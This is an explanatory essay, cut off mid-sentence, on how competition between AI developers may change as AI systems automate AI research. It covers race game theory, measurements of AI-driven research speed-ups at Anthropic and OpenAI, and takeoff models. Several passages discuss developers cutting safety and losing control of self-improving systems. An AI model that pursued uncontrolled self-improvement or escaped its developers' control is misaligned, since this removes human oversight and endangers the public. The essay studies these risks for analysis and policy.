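# How competition between AI developers changes as AI approaches recursive self-improvement

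## What is recursive self-improvement, and how close is it?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research better. People may still do most, a little or none of the work. Frontier developers, the companies and state projects that train AI models at or near the highest capability, already use their models to help build the next ones. They also compete for customers, investors, chips and staff, and the governments of the United States and China compete with each other over AI. If the process grows strong enough, AI capabilities could rise much faster than before, a period that writers on AI call a takeoff. A developer that enters a takeoff a few months ahead might leave its rivals far behind, but it might also lose control of its own systems. Both possibilities affect the choice between racing,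 which means developing as fast as possible whatever the risk, and pacing, which means holding capability growth to a rate that safety work can match.

### From Good's machine to the present term

In 1965 I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, he argued, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The sceptical essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces today's debate to that passage. Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s and may have coined it, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

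These economists dispute Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Each new idea may be harder to find than the last, or progress may depend on something the machine cannot speed up, such as the production of computing hardware. In either case, better machines might design only slightly better machines, and the growth would gradually stop.

Developers now use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in two senses. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses it strictly, to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic says that this has not happened. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) uses it more broadly, to mean any process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI. In that sense, it began some time ago. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin seems to have meant the broad sense in October,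 when he said that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", as quoted in *2027* on the personal blog therandomarchivist. The broad sense suits a study of competition better, because a developer can gain on its rivals even when AI does only part of the work of developing its successor.

A model that thinks longer about one problem may answer it better, but the model itself doesn't change. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey article, therefore defines the boundary of recursive self-improvement by whether the system keeps the change and whether the improved system then takes part in the next round of improvement.

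Recursive self-improvement in the inclusive sense has three stages. First, AI assists research by doing large pieces of a task under close human direction. Next, it leads research under supervision. A person gives a high-level instruction, the system does most of the task, and the person checks the work. Finally, AI works alone, from finding a problem to putting the solution into use. These stages correspond to the top three levels of a six-level scale by the research organisation Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes.

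### The competitors and the games they may be playing

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic, which makes Claude, wants a place at the frontier so that it can press its views on safety. It also competes for investors, and Salvaggio reports that it sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its November 2026 share offering. Google is defending its search and cloud businesses. Meta wants its own models for its social networks, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, wants a frontier position for his group of companies. The Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, want to match the American models, although US export controls keep the best chips from them.

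The US government competes for geopolitical advantage. RAND, a research organisation that advises it, thinks the government should spend money now to keep its options open (Clark, *Import AI 473*). The Chinese government wants AI that does not depend on American hardware. One step in that direction is a Chinese benchmark for using AI to write faster low-level code for Huawei's chips (Clark, *Import AI 482*).

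Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It has exact names for the situations such competitors can be in. In this example, two developers, A and B, each choose to pace or race. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second, and the numbers are illustrative.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

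If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both racing is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. A promise to pace is unreliable here, since a developer that breaks it while the other keeps it gets 5 instead of 3.

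The prize for racing alone could instead be 2 rather than 5, perhaps because a developer that rushes ahead will probably lose control of its systems.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A does best to pace (3 against 2), and if B races, A does best to race (1 against 0). This is a coordination game with two Nash equilibria, one where both pace and one where both race. A's best choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks B is to pace. If A puts that probability at q, pacing brings 3q on average and racing brings 2q + (1 − q), so pacing is better when q is above one half. Good evidence that B has slowed can be enough to make A slow as well, whereas in the first table A would race even if it were certain that B had slowed.

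Tables like these leave out time, and the risk of disaster builds up over time. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a constant 2 per cent a month, the chance of getting through a year is 0.98 to the twelfth power, or 78.5 per cent, which leaves a 21.5 per cent chance of disaster. If the developer takes two years over the same work and thereby halves the hazard rate to 1 per cent a month, the total risk is 21.4 per cent, almost the same. Going slower reduces the total risk only if it lowers the hazard rate by a larger factor than it lengthens the work.

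### How much of the research AI already does

Most of the evidence comes from AI developers, and Anthropic has published a good deal of it. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it counts lines of code.

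In September 2026 Anthropic added an R&D Automation Index. To produce it, the company went through internal work records, including Slack messages, and placed the work on Epoch's scale. In August Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development. Mint reports that the share was under 1 per cent in February, while *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) dates the 1 per cent figure to March. More than 90 per cent of the work was at the collaborating level or above, and none of it was fully autonomous. Anthropic concedes that nobody has a standard method for such an index and that having AI systems evaluate AI work is risky (Business Today, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*).

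The share of the work that AI does is also different from how much it speeds up the work. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The parts that have not sped up limit the overall pace, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, human review has already become a bottleneck since Claude began writing most of the code.

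OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days' length under human direction. According to its November figures, agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents that fail about two-thirds of tasks of that length still need a lot of human direction. Success also varied widely by type of task. Agents completed 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those in writing the code that serves finished models. There is less evidence about Google. Huxiu reports that AI writes over 75 per cent of Google's production code, but that only 11.9 per cent of code changes went through with little human involvement. If that second-hand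 figure is right, the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how autonomously it works.

Two experiments show which parts of AI research still depend on people. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, using about $18,000 of computing, whereas two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent in a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, Epoch AI's InnovationEval, in which a model must invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the model had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent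 of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. This early result rests on a single comparison technique, but it fits Anthropic's report that its staff still have better judgement than its models about what to try.

### The METR assessment

On 5 November 2026 METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, reported on the pace of Anthropic's progress after spending eleven weeks with the company's internal data and staff. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives these figures and adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing used to train models) did not explain the change. METR attributed about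 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". Taken literally, this means AI assistance accounted for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 and would alone have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

Anthropic's earlier estimates were more cautious. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged a marked speed-up from AI but placed it below twofold. A confidential version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just under twofold and allowed that the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In September, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold speed-up in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with that model. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to the AI commentator thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.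 These estimates differ less than the headlines suggested. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outsiders cannot check the 1.9 figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The figure also covers only one company and rests on benchmarks made up of well-specified tasks. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI may accelerate in "narrow" abilities, such as optimising code against a clear score, without a matching acceleration in the "broad" abilities that matter to the rest of the economy.

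Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about twelve times as productive, double what they had reported a few months before. Overall progress had only doubled in speed. Part of the gap must be exaggeration, since people tend to overrate such gains, and part arises because experiments need computing as well as labour. Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling the speed of progress would take a productivity gain ten times the roughly fourfold one it was then reporting. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guessed that researchers working five times as fast would be enough. The twelvefold gain reported in November looks closer to Redwood's guess.

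### Whether a takeoff is near

A takeoff requires each improvement to lead to another that is at least as large in proportion. Better tools can double the speed of research once without causing a takeoff, if the speed then stays at the new level. A takeoff driven by better algorithms, training methods and data on existing chips is called a software intelligence explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues tried in September 2026 to calculate how far off that point was. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For acceleration to sustain itself, a one-point gain must raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. They estimated from engineers' reports that the actual effect had been around 9 per cent per point since coding agents came into use. Over ten points, productivity would multiply by about 2.4 at 9 per cent and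 by about 4 at 15 per cent. They concluded that the feedback loops were not strong enough at the time, though they seemed to be strengthening. METR's survey suggests that the loops may have strengthened further. A doubling of productivity within a few months would meet the 15 per cent threshold if capability had risen by less than five points over the same period. This is a rough estimate from self-reports, and I would put little weight on it.

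Chan and colleagues similarly concluded that same month that the gains had not reached the threshold but were probably approaching it. The group includes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, a direct rival, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word-pieces that a model reads and writes) per day, and a model uses about 500,000 for a day of research. They argue that if models reached expert level at today's running costs, OpenAI's chips could support the equivalent of some twenty million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This workforce would build better models, which would further enlarge the workforce.

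Chan and colleagues name four things that could break the loop: ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and some processes take time, such as training runs of three months or more. They describe the evidence on these as mixed. They also tentatively extrapolate that AI would automate research projects of several months by mid-2028. This estimate can be reproduced from Anthropic's figures, which say that models could manage 12-hour software tasks in early 2026 and that this length was doubling about every four months. Seven more doublings by mid-2028 would give 1,536 hours, or roughly nine months of full-time work. However, the measure counts a task as within reach if the model succeeds half the time, and a trend in software tasks may not hold for research.

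Others expect a takeoff sooner. After the METR report, thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also cites the surprise of researchers such as Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR saw no clear evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which is the most important support for the short forecast, so outsiders can examine it less than the rest of the evidence.

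Sceptics make several arguments. Yann LeCun, another founder of modern machine learning, holds that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, disputed in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra amounted to general intelligence. Even if both are right, a takeoff could begin with systems that are good at AI research and mediocre at much else. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, objected more directly the same month that an intelligence explosion should be visible if it had begun, and that OpenAI's results on real research tasks looked flat. OpenAI's November figures are evidence against a plateau, though they may not cover the same tasks. Naam's reading was still fair for someone outside the labs. Even thezvi grants that public models alone show little sustained change of pace, and that the acceleration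 becomes clear only when one includes the models Anthropic has kept internal.

Salvaggio doubts Anthropic's motives because the company commissioned the METR report, kept back its best evidence and was about to sell shares. The suspicion is reasonable, but it fits badly with the August episode, when the public version of Anthropic's report claimed less than the private one. Theoretical work supports the sceptics better. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that truly runaway growth is harder to reach than recent economic models imply, and that the time each cycle of improvement takes matters more than those models allow. Wen's *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reviewed the published experiments and found systems that keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at improving themselves, but none that yet showed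 reliable acceleration.

Better data would narrow the disagreement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that there is no agreed measure of research automation. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold calculation needs figures on how much computing power the developers use to run AI researchers, but they found none in public. The developers have a competitive reason to keep such figures to themselves. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that the details risked giving others a roadmap for going faster.

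## Why do AI developers race, and what do the basic models predict?

Developers have most reason to race when a little more effort could decide who wins. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who has modelled technology races, describes competitive pressure as the slope of a curve. The curve shows how a competitor's chance of winning changes with the effort it invests, while its rival's effort stays the same. It is flat if luck decides the outcome, or if one side is so far ahead that more effort by either side makes no difference. It is steep when the rivals are level and effort reliably improves performance.

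Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, use a formula for the chance of winning a race. If A leads B in performance by d, A wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where m measures how decisive a given lead is. When m = 10 and the rivals are level, an extra 0.01 of performance adds about 2.5 percentage points to a developer's chance of winning. Once A leads by 0.3, it has a 95 per cent chance of winning, and the same improvement adds only about 0.45 points for either side. When m = 1, the outcome is mostly chance, and the improvement adds just 0.25 points even between level rivals.

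Dafoe expects rising competitive pressure to drive some developers out and to make the rest spend more on winning and less on whatever else they value. Competition reduces safety only where safety doesn't help a developer win. If customers refuse unreliable models, for example, competition will make models more reliable. Because any gain in one competitor's chance of winning is a loss for the others, together they spend more on winning than is good for them. Dafoe points out that this can happen even when each competitor risks only itself, though it gets worse when the risk falls on others too.

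A race can be more dangerous, though, when one rival is behind than when the rivals are level. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper on races between states, that a capable laggard facing a bitter enemy may gamble on an unsafe version of a technology, and that the shared risk then falls if the laggard catches up. They compare the laggard to a runner just behind the leaders who can win only by cutting a corner. The slope measures the return on slightly more effort, so it does not capture a gamble this large.

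### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. Here e is enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team does not care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

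Suppose there are two teams, both know that the leader is Δ ahead in capability, and the leader chooses safety s. To overtake, the follower must go just below s − Δ. It then wins, and its expected payoff is about s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower gets (1 − e)s on average. Staying behind is at least as good when

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

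The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. If it sets a higher level, the follower has a reason to overtake.

With a capability lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without giving the follower a reason to overtake, which leaves an 80 per cent risk of disaster. If enmity is 0.4, the maximum rises to 0.5. At that level, the follower could win with safety just under 0.3, for a payoff of about 0.3, or stay behind for the same payoff (0.6 × 0.5). If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, overtaking would bring the follower about 0.4 and staying behind only 0.36. These results match the rule that Armstrong and colleagues state. Emery-Xu and colleagues derive the same rule as the limiting case of their model in which the better performer always wins.

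The percentages depend on a scale where complete safety means giving up exactly one unit of capability, so they are not forecasts. On that scale, a lead of 0.2 makes up for a fifth of the lost capability. For real developers too, a lead gives room for safety, and hostility between rivals reduces how much safety the same lead will produce.

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when teams know less. Their formulas give these disaster risks for enmity 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2:

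| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, because a team that cannot tell whether it is ahead has less reason to take risks. Teams that know only their own capability take the most risk when they are weak, but weak teams seldom win. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races, which are more common. Races are therefore more dangerous when capability is public than when teams know only their own, though this can reverse if enmity is low and capability matters little.

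Adding teams usually raises the risk. In the no-information case, each team becomes less likely to win, so it has less to lose by cutting its own safety. But when teams know only their own capability, and capability affects who wins far more than corner-cutting does, having more teams makes a weak, reckless winner less likely.

The finding on public information depends heavily on the assumption that the best performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed luck to affect who wins and found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads are decisive. In their worked case, with enmity 0.9, public information becomes the more dangerous of the two once m exceeds about 6, the level at which a performance lead of 0.1 wins roughly 65 per cent of the time. Below that level, the benefit of learning that a rival is far away outweighs the danger of learning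 that it is close. Disclosures such as Anthropic's automation index could therefore calm a race or intensify it, depending on how decisive small leads are in AI, which nobody has measured.

### Short races and long ones

The Oxford model leaves out the money companies earn during the race. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes it. Two developers need W steps to reach supremacy in some field of AI, which brings a prize B, and they share a market worth b at each step. Working safely costs c per step. Working unsafely saves that cost and is s times as fast, but a developer that cuts corners throughout loses everything with probability p. The model then simulates a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are conditionally safe, meaning they start safely and then copy their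 rival's last move.

The main runs use B = 10,000, b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. The prize is worth 100 per step in a race of 100 steps, which outweighs the market, but only 0.01 per step in a race of a million steps, where it hardly matters.

In the short race, set the prize per step to 1 and ignore the small market income. With a 60 per cent risk, a developer's payoffs are:

| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
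|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | 0.6 | 0.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the two developers end up with 0.3 each instead of 0.5. Two unsafe developers get 0.75(1 − p) each, so both would be better off safe when p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33 per cent here. Copying favours safety only if safety earns more than unsafe development against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which requires p to be above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 per cent. When p is between 33 and 78 per cent, unsafe development takes over even though both developers would be better off safe. Conditional safety does not help, because a developer that starts safely has already fallen behind by the time it responds.

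This range widens with more competitors. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the work, derives the upper limit for any number of teams. For five teams, the limit is 94 per cent.

Han and colleagues argue that regulation would do harm when the risk of disaster is below 33 per cent, because all the developers in the model gain from speed. They also tested disasters that hit every competitor, and the thresholds for short races stayed the same, but the model does not count harm to people outside the race. A loss of control over advanced AI would affect those people most, so the argument against regulation does not extend to that case.

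In the long race, market income matters most and safe strategies usually prevail, sometimes even when this lowers developers' earnings. For example, if inspectors catch unsafe work half the time and a developer who is caught earns nothing for that step, the model's payoffs favour always-safe over always-unsafe developers at every level of risk. Yet when the risk is below 33 per cent, developers would all earn more if they all worked unsafely. Han and colleagues conclude that policy in a long race may need to encourage risk-taking, but their analysis again leaves out the effects on outsiders.

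Without inspections, safety in the long race depends on conditional strategies, in which a developer acts safely only if its rival does. These beat always-unsafe strategies when the risk of disaster is above 25 per cent. I think that threshold is too low, because the payoff table leaves out the disaster risk for a conditionally safe developer that copies an unsafe rival, even though it then acts unsafely in almost every step. Including that risk would raise the threshold to 50 per cent. I therefore doubt the earlier version's conclusion that reciprocity is enough in a long race, even with weak monitoring.

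People do not follow the model closely either. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants play a similar game with a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The model, with one strategy added, predicted different dominant strategies at 60 and 90 per cent, but unsafe choices were about as common at both. The model fitted the data only with a lot of random behaviour added. Participants responded more to each other. A rival's unsafe move nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe reply in the fullest estimates. Falling behind also made unsafe choices more likely, but this effect was weaker and statistically significant in only some specifications. Both findings come from analyses not planned in advance.

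*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026) tested seven language models in the same race, with two to five players. It found that the models had no common strategy and that adding players had no consistent effect. Models that could recall the rules sometimes lost track of the race or miscalculated payoffs, so the models' choices are weak evidence about competition.

### When the choice is to start self-improvement

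*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) models the decision to start recursive self-improvement as a game between two players. Each player gains 1 by starting, and each start causes both players an expected damage of r. If the damages add up, starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other does. At r = 0.25, both start and both gain. At r = 0.75, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both start and get −0.5 each, although both would get 0 if neither started. At r = 1.5, neither starts, because the damage a player would do to itself is larger than its gain.

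The result changes if both projects would fail for the same reason, perhaps because nobody knows how to control such systems, so that one start does as much damage as two. At r = 1.5, a player should still hold back if its rival does. But if the rival has started, the player should join, because joining brings −0.5 and abstaining brings −1.5. This is a coordination game with two equilibria, one where both hold back and a worse one where both start. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two versions. He suggests that players could end up in the worse equilibrium because they are used to everyone else pushing ahead. Developers who believe the risk is very high may therefore still race.

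### What a takeoff may break

The race models assume a fixed finish line, but in a takeoff each advance may bring the next one closer, turning a long race into a short one. Developers now earn income from each model they release, as in the long race. With Han and colleagues' values, the prize per remaining step exceeds the market income from each step once fewer than 2,500 steps remain. Developers that had acted safely for years could then lose their incentive to do so. There may also be no finish line. If rivals can still catch up after one of them builds a very capable system, developers lose less by coming second and have less reason to cut corners.

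Teams in the Oxford model also choose their safety level only once. A developer in a takeoff could race early and use the time it gained to work on safety later, if it still had control of its systems. More recent work removes only some of these limits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the timing of a race but assumes that both players learn about safety at a fixed rate. If AI systems do safety research, that rate will depend partly on how much computing power each developer gives them.

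The basic models also largely leave out how developers react to each other. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they go straight to the equilibrium without modelling how teams reach it. Conditionally safe developers do respond to a rival, but they always know its last move. Real developers face a monitoring lag, a delay before they learn that a rival has sped up or stopped, and a lag of a few months would matter more during a takeoff. Other models let rivals watch and react, or treat the players as states, as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) does.

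Finally, the Oxford model fixes the capability lead before anyone chooses how safe to be. If self-improvement widened a lead from 0.2 to 0.8, a leader facing enmity 1 could raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.8. But the prospect of this would make a small early lead far more valuable, giving rivals more reason to cut corners on safety while they were still close. If self-improvement instead helped followers catch up, the lead that lets the leader be safer would disappear.

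## Does self-improvement widen the leader's lead?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that because AI systems can help to make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quotes him among industry leaders who take an intelligence explosion seriously. Self-improvement can widen a lead in capability even if the follower falls no further behind in time. But that lead can close within months, and a follower that copies the leader may keep it small from the start.

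### A lead in months and a lead in capability

Many models of self-improvement start from one equation, which Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also takes as its starting point:

rate of improvement = k × A^r

A is the capability of the AI system. The exponent r measures how strongly gains in capability speed up further improvement. The constant k measures how fast a developer improves its AI at a given level of capability, and depends partly on the developer's chips.

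When r is 1, doubling capability also doubles the rate of improvement, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. Each doubling takes longer than the last when r is below 1, and less time when r is above 1. At r = 2, for example, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the second takes three and the third one and a half, so infinitely many doublings fit into twelve months. The equation has a vertical asymptote at that point, where capability becomes infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen, and takes the asymptote as a sign that some limit must apply before then.

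If a follower moves along the same path as the leader three months later, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's always equals the factor by which the leader has improved in the last three months. Under exponential growth with a doubling every six months, that ratio stays at 1.41. At r = ½, capability grows with the square of time, and the ratio falls from 1.78 after one year to 1.19 after three, even though the follower is still three months behind.

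At r = 2, the leader's capability equals 1/(kT), where T is the number of months it has left before the asymptote. The follower has T + 3 months left, so the leader's capability is (T + 3)/T times the follower's. That ratio is 1.25 when the leader has twelve months left, 2 when it has three and 4 when it has one. The ratio grows even though the follower's progress is also accelerating and the follower stays exactly three months behind.

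The ratio falls again if both developers reach the same limit on capability. In the next table, the leader starts at a capability of 1 with twelve months left, and neither developer can exceed 12.

| Month | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 11 | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| 12 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| 13 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 14 | 12 | 12 | 1 |

The leader is at least twice as capable as the follower for four months, and then the two are level. A real ceiling would probably slow both developers as they approached it, so the leader's largest lead would be smaller. A leader that hoped to trade a large capability lead for safety, as the Oxford race model allows, would have to do so within those few months.

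Both developers have the same k in this example. If they started level but the follower's k were half the leader's, the leader would reach 4 after nine months and the follower after eighteen. The lead in time would therefore grow as well. A difference in chips can matter more than a head start.

These ratios also depend on how one measures capability, so "twice as capable" has no meaning until someone chooses a scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which improve steadily on the usual Elo scale but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The problem doesn't arise in many of the models, which use measures of efficiency, such as how many AI researchers a developer can run on the same chips.

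### Faster than exponential, without an asymptote

Ord's main correction, published in August 2026, is that growth faster than exponential need not lead to an asymptote, a date at which capability becomes infinite. In the standard equation such growth always does, but only because the equation makes the rate of improvement a power of capability (A). If the rate is A × log A instead, capability eventually outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date.

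The more important part of his argument concerns the generation time, his term for how long one round of improvement takes. The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, but developers have to design, train and test a system before it can help with the next one. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into a year, so there can be no asymptote, however large the finite gain from each round. An asymptote requires the rounds to shorten towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period.

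Ord thinks this very unlikely. AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but that software accounts for only a small part of what makes a model good at research. Better methods for the main training run take months to produce a better model, and a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades to develop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also models a delay between a gain in capability and the faster research it enables, with only part of each gain surviving the development process.

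A lead can still widen if growth has no asymptote. Suppose capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, a pattern Ord uses as an example of growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote. After those three months, a developer with a three-month lead has 1.72 times its follower's capability. If the pattern continues for another three months, the same lead gives it 3.36 times the follower's capability.

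In the path Ord finds plausible, capability first grows exponentially at human speed. Growth then accelerates as AI shortens each round of improvement, becomes exponential again at machine speed once the rounds can get no shorter, and finally levels off at a ceiling. The leader's advantage in capability would change with the growth rate. If each round improves capability by half and takes three months, a developer three months ahead is 1.5 times as capable as its rival. Once rounds take one month, the same three-month lead makes it 1.5 cubed, or about 3.4, times as capable. That ratio holds until the leader nears the ceiling, and then it shrinks.

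Ord suggests that governments might require developers to report their generation times. This would help outsiders, who cannot tell from a few months of growth figures whether an intelligence explosion is under way.

### How fast could software progress become?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that automating AI research could set off a software intelligence explosion. Davidson and Tom Houlden then estimated its size in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They consider a developer that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, while its computing power stays constant. They estimate a probability of about 60 per cent that the developer would then make at least three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, in one year, and about 20 per cent that it would make ten. They attribute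 half of recent progress to software, so achieving three years of overall progress through software alone would require six years of software progress in that one year.

They expect automation to make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast at first, with a median of 8. After that, progress accelerates only if doubling the total research effort to date more than doubles the quality of the software. Their median estimate is that each doubling of effort doubles quality 1.2 times, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They also assume that software can improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches its limits.

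The 1.2 and the exponent r in the growth equation are different quantities, although both have their threshold at 1. Davidson and Houlden's median values correspond to an exponent of about 1.05, at which each doubling takes about 3 per cent less time than the last. Growth accelerates much more slowly than at r = 2, so in their model a lead widens mainly because of the initial jump in speed. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so a three-month lead is a factor of 2. After an eightfold speed-up, it would double about every eleven days. A leader that automated its research three months before its rival would be eight doublings ahead, a factor of 256, when the rival did the same. On their measure, this is like running 256 times as many AI researchers on the same chips. These researchers would do much less than 256 times the research, because they would duplicate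 each other's work and compete for computing power.

The jump may be less abrupt than this. If weaker systems speed up research first, as METR found at Anthropic, they will already have made some of the easier improvements. Davidson and Houlden tested a version with gradual automation and got similar main results, but a rival that also automates gradually would not face a sudden 256-fold jump.

Davidson and Houlden have little evidence for their model's inputs. They started from an Epoch AI estimate of 1.4 doublings for computer vision. They raised this to about 4 to account for gains in capability and improvements after the main training run, then lowered it to 1.2 because computing power is fixed and ideas get harder to find. These adjustments are far larger than the difference between 1.2 and the threshold of 1. Their estimate of the limits includes a 3- to 30-fold gain from learning algorithms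 better than the brain's, but they give no reason why the gain could not be 3,000-fold. A wider range would make very large explosions more likely in the model. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, by contrast, doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one factor of ten. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers.

They also assume that extra AI researchers can partly make up for a shortage of computing power. Whitfill and Wu tested this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily developers replace one input with another when relative prices change. If it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes and more researchers can compensate for less computing power, whereas a value below 1 means they are complements and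 a shortage of either limits overall progress.

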